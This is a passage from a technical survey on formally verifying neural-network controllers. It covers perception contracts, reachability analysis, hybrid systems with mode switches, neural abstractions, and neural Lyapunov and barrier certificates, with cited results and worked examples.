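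| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Sampled estimates within the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the contract during simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Runs that stayed in the computed reachable set | 29 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Runs that met the safety requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Runs under excluded conditions that violated it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

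The safety theorem requires every estimate to lie within the contract, and neither system comes close. Each simulated landing involved about 1,000 estimates. If 98.6% of them lie within the contract and the misses are independent, fewer than one landing in a million has no misses. All but one of the 30 simulated landings stayed in the computed set, so most misses seem to be harmless, but the proof does not guarantee this.

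By Hoeffding's inequality, about 34,500 samples are enough to ensure, with 99.9% confidence, that the true percentage is at most one point below the measured one. Li and colleagues used 40,000 samples for the aircraft, but they fitted the contract to those same samples, and the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn. Measuring the percentage on fresh samples would make the guarantee valid.

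A contract is hard to use while the machine is running, because looking up M(x) requires the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes a map from the estimate to a limit on its error. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, similarly compute the set of states that could have produced an estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. If a car ahead appears to be 30 metres away but could be anywhere between 22 and 34, the controller uses 22.

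Miao and colleagues tested the correction on 45 simulated driving scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. It prevented the violation in 33 and lengthened the corrected drives by an average of 2.8%. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to states outside the computed sets. They learned these sets from data with a neural network, so the correction has no proof of conformance either.

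### Worst-case images and sampled starting states

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) again uses generated images, but uses probability only for the starting state. It assumes that for every state and all real surroundings, the generator can produce an image within a distance ε of the real one. This turns the recall metric into a claim about every possible image. The verifier must then cover all images within ε of any generated one. If the assumption holds, the computed reachable sets also contain the real machine's states.

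To avoid verifying a whole region of starting states, Ma and colleagues draw N of them at random and verify each separately for a fixed number of steps. If k of the proofs succeed, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

k/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

With the 2,000 starting states used and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.030, so the guarantee cannot exceed 97.0% even if every proof succeeds. A more precise formula for the case where every proof succeeds gives 99.85%. The starting states must come from the same distribution as in operation, but the surroundings can be the worst possible for each state. The guarantee would therefore still hold if 4% of runs were foggy, provided that the generator can produce foggy images.

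That condition is the weak point, because a finite number of photographs cannot establish a limit for all surroundings, and Ma and colleagues report no measured value of ε. They argue that the assumption requires enough training data and a sufficiently expressive generator. For a test with a physical model car, they used 400 hand-labelled photographs to adapt a generator from a driving simulator. A larger ε would make the assumption more plausible but the proof harder, because the verifier would have to account for the pixels varying independently within that distance. The images had only 8 × 16 grey pixels.

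### Searching simulators for failures

A simulator can also help disprove safety. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) searches for all starting states from which a controller eventually fails. Chakraborty and Bansal place a grid over the state space, render one image per grid point and record the controller's action. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, then works backwards in time from the unsafe states. For each grid point, it approximates how close a run starting there comes to an unsafe state.

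This saves time because runs that pass through the same region use the same images. For a taxiing aircraft with three state variables, the grid had about a million points and the analysis took 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every point would have taken 67.5 days. For an indoor robot with five state variables, the corresponding figures are 6.5 days and about 11,000 days.

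The search found failures that are hard to find by chance. About 110 metres along the runway, the aircraft's network misidentified a marking at the side as the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find a single case. The aircraft stayed on the runway when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. But from a position further along, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because the network could not detect the centre line properly. The indoor robot drove into a wall that its network seemed to treat as open space, and changing the wall's colour corrected the planned path.

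The aircraft, runway and steering rule are the same as in the proof by Katz and colleagues. They trained their generator on images from a stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway. If both studies measure from the same end, the misleading marking lies outside that stretch. In that case, the proof does not cover the marking, and the recall metric could not reveal the omission, because it compares the generator only with images from the same stretch.

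Engineers can replay a suspected failure in the simulator to confirm that the simulated loop is unsafe. If the method finds no failures, the loop could still be unsafe, because the method interpolates between grid points without bounding the error. It can therefore miss a failure caused by an image that appears only between grid points. In the taxiing study, neighbouring points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway, 1.5 metres apart along it and about half a degree apart in heading.

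## Mode switches: bounds across a discontinuity

The systems described so far follow a single law of motion, but many machines switch between several. A heater is on or off, a car changes gear, and a walking robot's foot is either in the air or on the ground. When such a system switches, its next state can jump. Linear bounds on a smooth function get tighter as the input range shrinks, but they don't if the range contains a jump.

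### Modes, guards and resets

The standard model of a switching system is the hybrid automaton, which consists of modes and transitions between them. Each transition has a guard, the condition for changing mode. The definition in *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) also includes an invariant for each mode, which holds as long as the system stays in that mode, and optional resets, which instantly change the continuous state during a transition.

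A thermostat has two modes, heating and off. Suppose the guard for switching off is a temperature of at least 22 degrees, and the invariant of the heating mode is a temperature of at most 22.5. The heater may then switch off once the room reaches 22 degrees, and must do so before it exceeds 22.5. If the heater switches on again at 18 degrees, it can be in either mode when the room is at 20, so the verifier has to store the mode along with the temperature. For a bouncing ball, the guard is a height of zero with a downward velocity, and the reset might replace the velocity v with −0.5v.

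A verifier can handle a switch at a known time with existing methods. If a rocket drops a stage 120 seconds after launch, the verifier can unroll the loop and use different equations before and after the switch. If an outside event triggers the switch, such as a driver changing gear or a component failing, the proof must cover every event that could occur at each step. Switches that depend on the state are harder, because the function that maps each state to the next can jump at the guard.

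### ReLU networks switch without jumping

A ReLU network is also a switched system. As Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe show in *Neural Abstractions* (2023), each activation pattern, which records which neurons are on, corresponds to a mode. The inputs that produce the pattern form a region with flat sides, and the network is linear plus a constant within it. For one hidden layer, the output is

W₂ · diag(c) · (W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

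where c contains a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

The two-neuron network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has four modes, with the laws 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0. On the boundary x₁ = x₂, where the second neuron turns off, 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ are equal. Because ReLU networks are continuous, neighbouring laws agree on their shared boundary.

Such a network can only approximate a jump with a steep ramp. For example, ReLU(1000x + 1) − ReLU(1000x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −0.001 to 0. Outside that interval it matches a step at 0, but just below 0 it is wrong by almost 1. A proof about the ramp does not cover a real system that starts inside the interval.

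### The tightest lines around a step

To bound a jump without approximating it, a verifier needs linear bounds on the step function

H(z) = 1 if z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. An upper line has to be at least 1 at z = 0 and at z = u, and at least 0 at z = l. The lowest lines that meet these conditions pass through the point (0, 1):

H(z) ≤ 1 + mz, for any m between 0 and 1/|l|.

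A lower line has to be at most 0 for every negative z. Since a line is continuous, it must also be at most 0 at z = 0, even though the step is already 1 there. The highest such lines that also stay below 1 at z = u are

H(z) ≥ nz, for any n between 0 and 1/u.

Any other valid line is looser than one of these. The slopes m and n are adjustable, like the slope α of a ReLU's lower line, but at z = 0 the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is 0 for any choice of slopes.

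On a range of width w centred on zero, the usual bounds on a ReLU are w/4 apart at zero, and those on a sine are at most w²/8 apart. The bounds on a step are 1 apart at zero, however small w is. Their average distance over the range is also 1, whatever their slopes, because the average of a linear function over a range is its value at the midpoint. Shrinking the range therefore does not close the gap, but splitting it exactly at the jump makes the bounds exact.

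Halving the range may never achieve this. In the range from −0.1 to 0.2, for example, zero lies a third of the way along. After each halving, it lies one third or two thirds of the way along the piece that contains it. After 20 halvings, that piece is less than a millionth wide, but the gap is still 1.

The verifier therefore has to split on the guard. If the guard is g(x) ≥ 0, the computation graph can include a neuron z = g(x), which the verifier can always split at zero, as it does for a ReLU. The multipliers β then apply the condition to the bounds for the rest of the graph. This also works for slanted guards such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, whose boundary no split on a single state variable can match.

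CLIPPER, the closed-loop verifier of Akinwande and colleagues, would need changes to do this. It defines systems without modes, guards or resets, and it splits state variables along a grid. If the constraint defining a split does not lie on a grid line, CLIPPER extends both parts outwards to the grid, so they overlap. This is harmless for a smooth function, but if the guard lies in the overlap, both parts still contain the jump.

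### A vehicle that passes an obstacle on either side

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at sideways position 0. If its own position x is zero or more, it moves one metre to the right, and otherwise one metre to the left:

next(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and x − 1 otherwise.

If x starts between −0.1 and 0.1, the vehicle never comes close to the obstacle and ends up between 1 and 1.1 or between −1.1 and −1.

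To bound this with a single pair of lines, the verifier writes the map as x + 2H(x) − 1. Substituting the bounds on the step gives

−1 + (1 + 2n)x ≤ next(x) ≤ 1 + (1 + 2m)x.

The tightest limits, with m = n = 0, put the next position between −1.1 and 1.1, which includes the obstacle. Adjusting the slopes cannot exclude it, because at x = 0 the bounds are −1 and 1 for all m and n. Splitting in the wrong place does not help either. Splitting at 0.02 gives the exact range for the right-hand part, 1.02 to 1.1, but the left-hand part still has the range −1.1 to 1.02.

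Splitting at zero gives two intervals, −1.1 to −1 and 1 to 1.1. Both are exact except for the end point −1, which the vehicle approaches but never reaches. The verifier must then keep the two intervals separate, because the smallest interval that contains both also contains the obstacle.

### Modes as 0-or-1 variables

A verifier can also represent the mode by a variable b that is 0 or 1 and leave the case distinction to a mixed-integer solver. For the vehicle, the constraints are

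−0.1(1 − b) ≤ x ≤ 0.1b and next = x + 2b − 1.

If b is 1, x must lie between 0 and 0.1, and if b is 0, x must lie between −0.1 and 0. At x = 0 the constraints allow either value of b, which adds one harmless extra case.

The solver usually begins by letting b take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints are then b ≥ 0, b ≥ 10x, b ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1 + 10x. These four limits are the flattest and steepest bounds on the step function derived above. The relaxed problem again includes the obstacle, with x = 0 and b = 0.5, and the solver excludes it only by branching on b.

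If the two modes have laws p(x) and q(x) with different slopes, the encoding needs a large constant M:

−M(1 − b) ≤ next − p(x) ≤ M(1 − b) and −Mb ≤ next − q(x) ≤ Mb.

When b is 1, the first pair of inequalities requires next = p(x), and the second pair has no effect as long as M is large enough. If M is too small, the constraints exclude real behaviour and the proof is unsound, but if M is much too large, the relaxed problem is loose. With more than two modes, each mode gets its own 0-or-1 variable, and the variables must sum to 1. Hybrid zonotopes include such variables in the description of a set, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent several separate pieces. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes for networks with memory.

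All these methods can run into a growing number of mode sequences. If every set crosses a guard at every step, two modes give 2, 4, 8 and then 16 cases, and more than a billion after 30 steps. An example is the map

next(x) = 2x − 1 if x ≥ 0, and 2x + 1 otherwise,

with x between −1 and 1. It stretches each half of the range over the whole range, so every sequence of modes can occur.

This growth is sometimes avoidable. In the stretching map, both halves cover the same interval after each step, so the verifier can merge them without losing precision. In the obstacle example, merging would be harmful, but the number of cases stays at two because neither set crosses the guard again. The hard systems are those whose sets keep crossing guards and must stay separate.

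### Switching in continuous time

In continuous time, the states in a set can reach a guard at different times, whereas in a discrete-time model they all take each step together. Suppose a cart moves at 1 metre per second, starts between 0 and 0.5 metres, and changes mode at 1 metre. It reaches the guard between 0.5 and 1 second after it starts. At 0.75 seconds, it may or may not have switched, depending on where it started, so the verifier has to follow sets in both modes.

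The verifier also has to preserve the connection between the crossing time and the state. Let y be a variable that starts at 0 and rises by 1 per second in both modes. After one second y is exactly 1, whenever the switch happened. Suppose the verifier records only that y was between 0.5 and 1 at the crossing and that between 0 and 0.5 seconds remained. Adding the two ranges puts the final y between 0.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because the verifier ignored that both quantities depend on the crossing time, just as ignoring a shared input lost precision in the earlier examples with neurons and pixels.

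Another difficulty is grazing, where a path only just touches a guard. Suppose a ball is thrown upwards at a ceiling 5 metres above, and gravity slows it by 10 metres per second every second. If it starts at 10 metres per second, it touches the ceiling after one second. At 9.9 it never gets there, and at 10.1 it hits after 0.87 seconds. A 1% change in speed therefore makes the impact 13% earlier or prevents it. Near the grazing speed, the time of impact changes like a square root, whose slope grows without limit, so linear bounds on it are poor. The computed set may also touch a guard that no real path reaches, and the verifier then has to follow a transition that never happens.

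A system can also switch infinitely often in a finite time. If a ball loses half its speed at each bounce and its first flight lasts one second, the next flights last 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 seconds. All the bounces happen within two seconds, and a verifier that follows them one by one never gets past that moment. A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 degrees has a similar problem, since it would switch on and off endlessly at 20. Separate thresholds at 18 and 22 prevent this. If the temperature changes by at most one degree per minute, at least four minutes pass between switches, so a proof for one hour has to cover at most 15. Fixed update times also limit how often a controller can switch. A proof for unlimited time can't follow every switch, even if there are finitely many per hour, but methods such as multiple Lyapunov functions don't need to.

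### What no algorithm can decide

If a hybrid automaton can run for unlimited time, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it reaches a given mode. This follows from a similar result for programs with two counters that can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. Such programs are as powerful as any computer, so no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it stops. A hybrid automaton can simulate such a program by having a mode for each line and storing each counter value c as a number x = 2⁻ᶜ. Halving x adds 1 to the counter, doubling x subtracts 1, and the guard x = 1 tests for zero. The automaton reaches the mode for the final line exactly when the program stops.

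The automaton needs only two continuous variables, linear resets and a single starting state, so restricting the dynamics does not make the problem easy. Abate and colleagues note that complete methods exist only under strict conditions, even for linear dynamics.

If all laws and guards are linear, the problem is decidable for a fixed number of steps, because a verifier can try every sequence of modes and solve a linear program for each. Allowing a small error also helps, because the imitation of a program depends on telling apart values such as 2⁻⁵⁰ and 2⁻⁵¹, which no physical device could do for arbitrarily large counters. Ivanov and colleagues point to a weaker property, δ-decidability, which allows every constraint to be off by a small amount δ. With this tolerance, reachability within given limits is decidable for a large class of nonlinear hybrid systems. The tool dReach provides this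 guarantee, but in their tests it scaled less well than Flow*, which uses Taylor models and guarantees only sound bounds.

### Turning networks into hybrid systems

Verisig uses hybrid-system tools to verify neural networks. It relies on the fact that the sigmoid function σ satisfies a simple differential equation. For a neuron with input z, let g(t) = σ(tz). Then

g(0) = 0.5, dg/dt = z · g · (1 − g) and g(1) = σ(z).

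If z is 2, for instance, g starts at 0.5, initially rises at a rate of 0.5, and reaches σ(2) ≈ 0.88 at t = 1. So a tool that follows differential equations can compute a sigmoid by following g for one unit of artificial time.

Each layer becomes a mode, and all its neurons evolve together. When the clock reaches 1, a guard moves the system to the next layer's mode. The reset computes the next weighted sums, returns every g to 0.5 and sets the clock to zero. Because a clock triggers these switches, all states cross at the same time and there is only one sequence of modes. The network therefore adds none of the difficulties with guards described above, although the plant may add them.

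Ivanov and colleagues first applied Verisig to the MountainCar benchmark, using a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They divided the starting positions, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 intervals and tried to prove that the car always reaches the top with a reward of at least 90. They succeeded for 12 intervals, which took about three hours in total. In the remaining interval, they found that a car starting at −0.6 earned a reward of only 88. The intervals at both ends took longest, because a car starting there can reach the left-hand limit of the track, which triggers a mode switch in the plant.

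In the other case study, a quadrotor had to stay within 32 centimetres of a planned path. Its network chose one of eight actions at each of 30 steps, so 8³⁰ ≈ 10²⁷ action sequences were possible in principle. Ivanov and colleagues had to split the 10-centimetre-wide square of starting positions into 16 parts, and they proved the bound for all 16 in seven and a half hours. They attribute the difficulty to the discrete actions rather than to the plant's six state variables, and suggest skipping states that the tool has already verified.

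In experiments, a mixed-integer encoding with about 100 linear pieces per sigmoid was faster than Verisig on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. Tools such as CORA and CROWN-Reach now bound sigmoids directly, without translating the network into a hybrid system as Verisig does.

The paper also gives conditions under which exact verification of sigmoid networks is decidable. With one hidden layer, replacing each input y by e⁻ʸ turns the exponentials into powers, leaving a statement about polynomials that Tarski's method can decide. This requires certain exponentials of the biases and input limits to be rational. For deeper networks, the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, from number theory, is true.

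### Turning smooth dynamics into switched systems

Neural abstractions go in the opposite direction. Abate and colleagues start with a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x) and train a small ReLU network N to approximate f. The SMT solver dReal then searches for a state where the error exceeds a limit ε. If it finds one, they add this state to the training data and continue. If dReal proves that there is none, every path of the plant satisfies

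rate of change of x = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

because d can be defined as the difference between f and N. A safety proof for this system therefore also holds for the original plant.

Each activation pattern of N becomes a mode with a linear law, and SpaceEx, a tool for such systems, computes the reachable sets. A network with 26 hidden neurons has 67 million conceivable patterns, and checking each would require solving a linear program. Abate and colleagues instead go through the neurons one at a time and drop a branch as soon as no input can produce it. For a jet engine model with 26 neurons, they found only eight modes. They allow a transition between two modes if their regions share at least a corner. This is faster than checking whether any path crosses there, but it may include transitions that never occur.

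The table compares the total time, including training, with the time Flow* takes when applied directly to the plant. A dash means Flow* could not handle the model.

| Model | Hidden neurons | Modes | Neural abstraction, seconds | Flow*, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 26 | 8 | 215 | 1.3 |
| Steam governor | 12 | 29 | 219 | 62 |
| Exponential | 28 | 12 | 308 | failed after 1,034 |
| Water tank | 12 | 6 | 49 | – |
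| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 10 | 12 | 19 | – |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 22 | 32 | 59 | – |

Flow* was much faster on the first two models. The last three contain roots whose slope is infinite at zero. For example, the water level changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. Taylor models need derivatives, so Flow* fails there, while the abstraction needs only a bound on the error. All six models have at most three variables.

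*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares ReLU networks with two alternatives. One uses step functions in the last hidden layer, which makes the rate of change constant in each mode. The other, a sigmoid network, has only one mode but is nonlinear. The table shows averages over ten runs for the model Non-Lipschitz 2. The error is the sum of the limits for the two rates of change. These rates vary over ranges of 3 and 2.

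| Neurons | Error limit | Modes | Total seconds | Seconds for the reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1.97 | 73 | 33 | 16 |
| ReLU | 0.12 | 24 | 86 | 4 |
| Sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 368 | 266 |

Step functions have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train them. Edwards and colleagues instead trained them with particle swarm optimisation, a search method that works less well as networks grow. On a tank model with four variables, the step version had an error limit about three times that of the ReLU version and took about eleven times as long overall. The largest model they handled had six variables.

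Checking the error limit with an SMT solver is a major bottleneck. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) avoids it by dividing the state space into boxes and replacing f in each box with a linear function plus a proven error range. The network verifier Marabou can then compare this function with N. If Marabou reports a violation that does not hold for the true f, the method splits the box. It certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons for all ten models tested, including a spacecraft with seven variables, in at most 95 seconds each. The SMT solver dReal took more than an hour on eight of the ten.

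They also used CROWN to obtain the linear functions when f was a network. In this test, they took 89 hours to prove that a network with 67,000 parameters stays within 0.6 of one with 4.2 million. These experiments tested the error limit, not the reachable sets. Larger networks can have many more modes, and Abate and colleagues note that hybrid-system tools target models that rarely have more than a hundred modes.

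Neither method removes the problem of jumps. Mathiesen and colleagues assume that f is continuous. If f jumps by J, a continuous network has to be within ε of the values on both sides of the jump, so ε must be at least J/2. The map with the obstacle jumps by 2, so ε must be at least 1. The best network is then N(x) = x with a disturbance between −1 and 1, and the next position lies between −1.1 and 1.1, just as with a single linear enclosure. To keep the obstacle out of this range, the abstraction would need step neurons or a separate network for each mode.

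### Contact and bound propagation

Little work from 2025 and 2026 seems to apply linear bound propagation to systems with guards and resets. The closest example is Shen and Chou's DiffReach, a tool they used to plan how a robot pushes a T-shaped block, in simulation and with a real robot. A network trained on random pushes predicts the block's movement, and DiffReach bounds this network with CROWN rather than tracking separate modes for contact and no contact. Shen and Chou state that the guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and suggest adding an error bound from conformal prediction.

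How accurately a continuous network can model contact depends on the kind of contact. Suppose a robot's finger moves forward by a distance a towards a block that is a distance s away, and the block stops as soon as the finger does. The block then moves by ReLU(a − s), which a network can represent exactly. An impact, however, changes the velocity instantly. If a ball falling at 4 metres per second rebounds at 2, its velocity jumps by 6. Two almost identical balls, one just before the impact and one just after, have velocities that far apart, so a continuous network must be wrong by at least 3 metres per second for one of them.

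## Stability and safety without a time limit, with and without switching

A proof based on reachable sets holds up to a chosen moment, and every further second takes more computation. A certificate covers unlimited time with one check. It is a function of the state that must change in a restricted way as the system runs, for instance by always decreasing. To show this, the verifier proves an inequality about a single step, or about the rate of change at a single moment, so it doesn't have to unroll the loop and no wrapping effect builds up. Finding a suitable function is the hard part, and many researchers now train a neural network for this.

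### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at an equilibrium, a state x* where it stays at rest. For a system that moves in steps, V has to satisfy

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(next(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its initial value within 44 steps. Since V is zero only at x*, the state has to approach x*. The starting states from which this happens form the region of attraction.

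The inequality usually holds only near the equilibrium, so the proof also has to show that the system never leaves the region where it holds. That region depends on V and is rarely a box, but verifiers such as α,β-CROWN expect a box. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore check the following condition for every x in a box C:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(next(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and next(x) lies in C.

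If a run starts in C with V below ρ, the second part must hold, so the next state is also in C and has a lower V. The same argument then applies at every later step. States with V ≥ ρ need no proof. The verifier can search for the largest permitted ρ by bisection.

Earlier methods proved the decrease on the whole box and then took the largest set of the form V < c that fits inside it. Suppose each step multiplies both coordinates by 0.9, V is x₁² + x₂², and C is the square from −1 to 1. The older method certifies only the disc of radius 1, while the new condition certifies the whole square, which is 27% larger. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, only the new condition allowed a proof. With the older condition, Yang and colleagues always found violations during training, because the box may contain states from which the controller cannot recover.

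### Barrier functions

A barrier function B proves that a system stays safe, without requiring it to settle anywhere. B is negative at every unsafe state, and wherever B is zero or more, it satisfies

rate of change of B ≥ −αB

for some constant α > 0. Suppose B is a vehicle's distance from a wall and α is 1 per second. The vehicle may then approach at up to 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away, and not at all at the wall. A run that starts with B ≥ 0 keeps B ≥ 0 forever.

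A control barrier function weakens the requirement: at each state, at least one available action must satisfy the inequality. This proves that a safe action always exists, but the controller still has to choose one. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly and its limits form a box, the best action is at a corner of the box. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues uses this to replace the search over actions with a maximum over the corners, which can be included in the computation graph.

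### Gradients in the computation graph

For a plant that moves continuously at the rate f(x), the rate of change of V is

∇V(x) · f(x),

the slope of V in each direction times the speed in that direction, added up. If V is a network, its slopes follow from the chain rule. For a single neuron V = w·tanh(ax + b), for example, the slope is w·a·(1 − tanh²(ax + b)). α,β-CROWN adds such expressions to the graph as extra nodes and bounds them like any other operation. In a deeper network, the slopes of successive layers multiply, so the verifier also has to bound products of uncertain numbers.

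The derivative of a ReLU is a step function, so its linear bounds stay loose until the verifier splits at the jump. Smooth activation functions avoid this problem, and so do discrete-time systems, because their condition compares two values of V and contains no gradient.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) derived linear bounds specifically for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid. On the systems they could verify, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than the SMT solver dReal. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead bounds the second derivative of the whole expression by H, so a tangent plane errs by at most Hr²/2 within a distance r of the point where it touches.

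### Why proofs leave out the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V and its rate of change are both exactly zero. The margin is therefore zero, and splitting may never finish. Suppose x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + x₂, x₂ changes at the rate −x₂, and V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2. The rate of change of V is then

−x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Consider a box in which both variables run from 0 to w, and suppose the verifier bounds the three terms separately. For the total bound to be zero at the origin, the upper bounds on −x₁² and −x₂² have to start at zero and cannot slope downwards. The upper bound on x₁x₂ has to reach at least w² at the opposite corner, so the total is positive there. Halving w leaves a smaller box with the same problem.

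Many proofs therefore leave out a small ball around the equilibrium. A run that enters the ball may leave it again, so the certificate guarantees only that the run eventually stays in the smallest set of the form V ≤ c that contains the ball. The two-stage method instead leaves out a set V < c₁. V is decreasing on the boundary of this set, so a run that enters it cannot leave. In this method, the network's value at the equilibrium is also not exactly zero, so violations nearby are unavoidable.

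In continuous time, the proof must also show that runs cannot leave the box through its sides. The tutorial by Li and colleagues adds the condition that the velocity must not point outwards at any point on the box's faces where V is at most c₂, the level that defines the certified region.

### Neural barrier functions

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verify barrier functions for continuous-time plants in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and in each one compute linear bounds on the barrier function B, its gradient and the equations of motion.

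The method bounds the motion with Taylor expansions, replacing f with its tangent plane at a point c and adding an interval for the remainder. For x² between 1 and 1.2, with c = 1.1, the tangent is 2.2x − 1.21 and the remainder lies between 0 and 0.01. The second derivatives bound the remainder, so new functions don't need hand-written relaxations. McCormick planes then bound the products of gradient and motion.

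This gives one linear inequality per triangle, which the verifier can check at the corners. If the bounds prove neither the condition nor a violation, the verifier cuts the triangle across its longest edge and tries again. The table shows results for six benchmarks, all with tanh networks. The method certified the entire state space in every case, on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Control input | Regions examined | Seconds | Seconds with dReal |
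|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | no | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | no | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | no | 25,446 | 25 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | no | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | yes | 4,608 | 5.9 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | yes | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | not applicable |

Where dReal finished, the new method was more than 300 times faster. The first and last rows have hidden layers of the same size, but the last took over a thousand times as long, so the plant can affect the running time much more than the size of the network does. Two of the benchmarks have a control input. One is a cart-pole with four state variables. The other has two state variables, which change at the rates −x₁x₂ + u₁ and −x₂² + u₂, and the system has to avoid a disc of radius 0.3.

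The formula Vertovec and colleagues check has no condition for the edge of the state space. If B is positive somewhere on that edge, a run could leave there and reach states the proof does not cover. Either B has to be negative along the edge, or the proof needs a condition like the one on the faces of the box above.

### Control from partial measurements

The controllers so far receive the full state, but sensors often measure only part of it. The angle of a pendulum, for example, does not determine which way it is swinging. A controller can then use an observer, which keeps a running estimate of the state. At each step, the observer of Yang and colleagues predicts the next state from the equations of motion, then adds a correction that a network computes from the difference between the actual and the expected measurement. If the estimate is correct, this difference is zero and so is the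 correction.

The verifier has to track the true state and the estimation error together, which doubles the number of variables. V now has to decrease over pairs of state and error, so the proof covers the controller and observer jointly. The table shows the verification times.

| System | Controller receives | Variables in the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
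| Path tracking | full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

According to Yang and colleagues, these were the first certified neural controllers of this kind that work from partial measurements. Every controller and observer has only eight neurons per layer, so the long times come mainly from the number of variables. For the quadrotor, each lidar distance is the height divided by the cosine of the ray's angle, cut off at 5 metres. The verifier can include this formula in the graph, where it plays the same role as a camera model. Yang and colleagues name images as a possible next step. Their proofs assume that measurements are exact and that only the starting state and the initial estimate are uncertain.

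They also compared α,β-CROWN with an earlier verifier based on mixed-integer programs, using the earlier method's networks. α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds on a cart-pole, compared with 448 for the earlier verifier, and 217 seconds on a planar aircraft with six state variables, compared with 1,935. They also found an error in the earlier code. It was supposed to leave out only states in which all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value, but it left out every state in which any one of them is. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, the code skips 47% of the region. When its developers corrected the error, their method could no longer train a valid network for the aircraft.

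### Training with counterexamples

Training a certificate on random samples is not enough, because a single violation anywhere in the region invalidates it. Counterexample-guided training therefore adjusts the networks until the conditions hold on a list of states, then searches for new states that violate them and adds these to the list. It repeats both steps until the search finds no more violations.

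The search for violations can use a solver that also proves their absence, but this is slow. Yang and colleagues instead use gradient descent to find violations during training and run the verifier only at the end. Gradient descent may miss some violations, but this cannot make the final proof wrong.

Without a good starting point, new counterexamples appear faster than this kind of training can remove them. The two-stage method therefore begins with a rough estimate of the region of attraction. It trains V towards a function that is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the region's edge. It also picks samples from both sides of the estimated edge, because random samples would rarely land inside the region. For the cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. The certified regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods.

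Training can also use the verifier's bounds directly. Linear bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve the worst-case bound. In the tutorial's planar quadrotor example, networks trained this way took a fifth of the time to verify.

### Stable modes that are unstable together

A switched system can diverge even if each of its modes is stable. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, give an example with two linear modes, in which the state changes at the rate A₁x or A₂x:

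A₁ = [−0.2, −2; 1, −0.2] and A₂ = [−0.2, −1; 2, −0.2].

Both modes make the state spiral anticlockwise into the origin. In mode 1, the function V₁ = x₁² + 2x₂² shrinks at the rate 0.4V₁, because the cross terms cancel:

2x₁(−0.2x₁ − 2x₂) + 4x₂(x₁ − 0.2x₂) = −0.4x₁² − 0.8x₂² = −0.4V₁.

In mode 2, V₂ = 2x₁² + x₂² shrinks at the same relative rate. The spirals follow ellipses that are longer along the x₁ axis in mode 1 and along the x₂ axis in mode 2.

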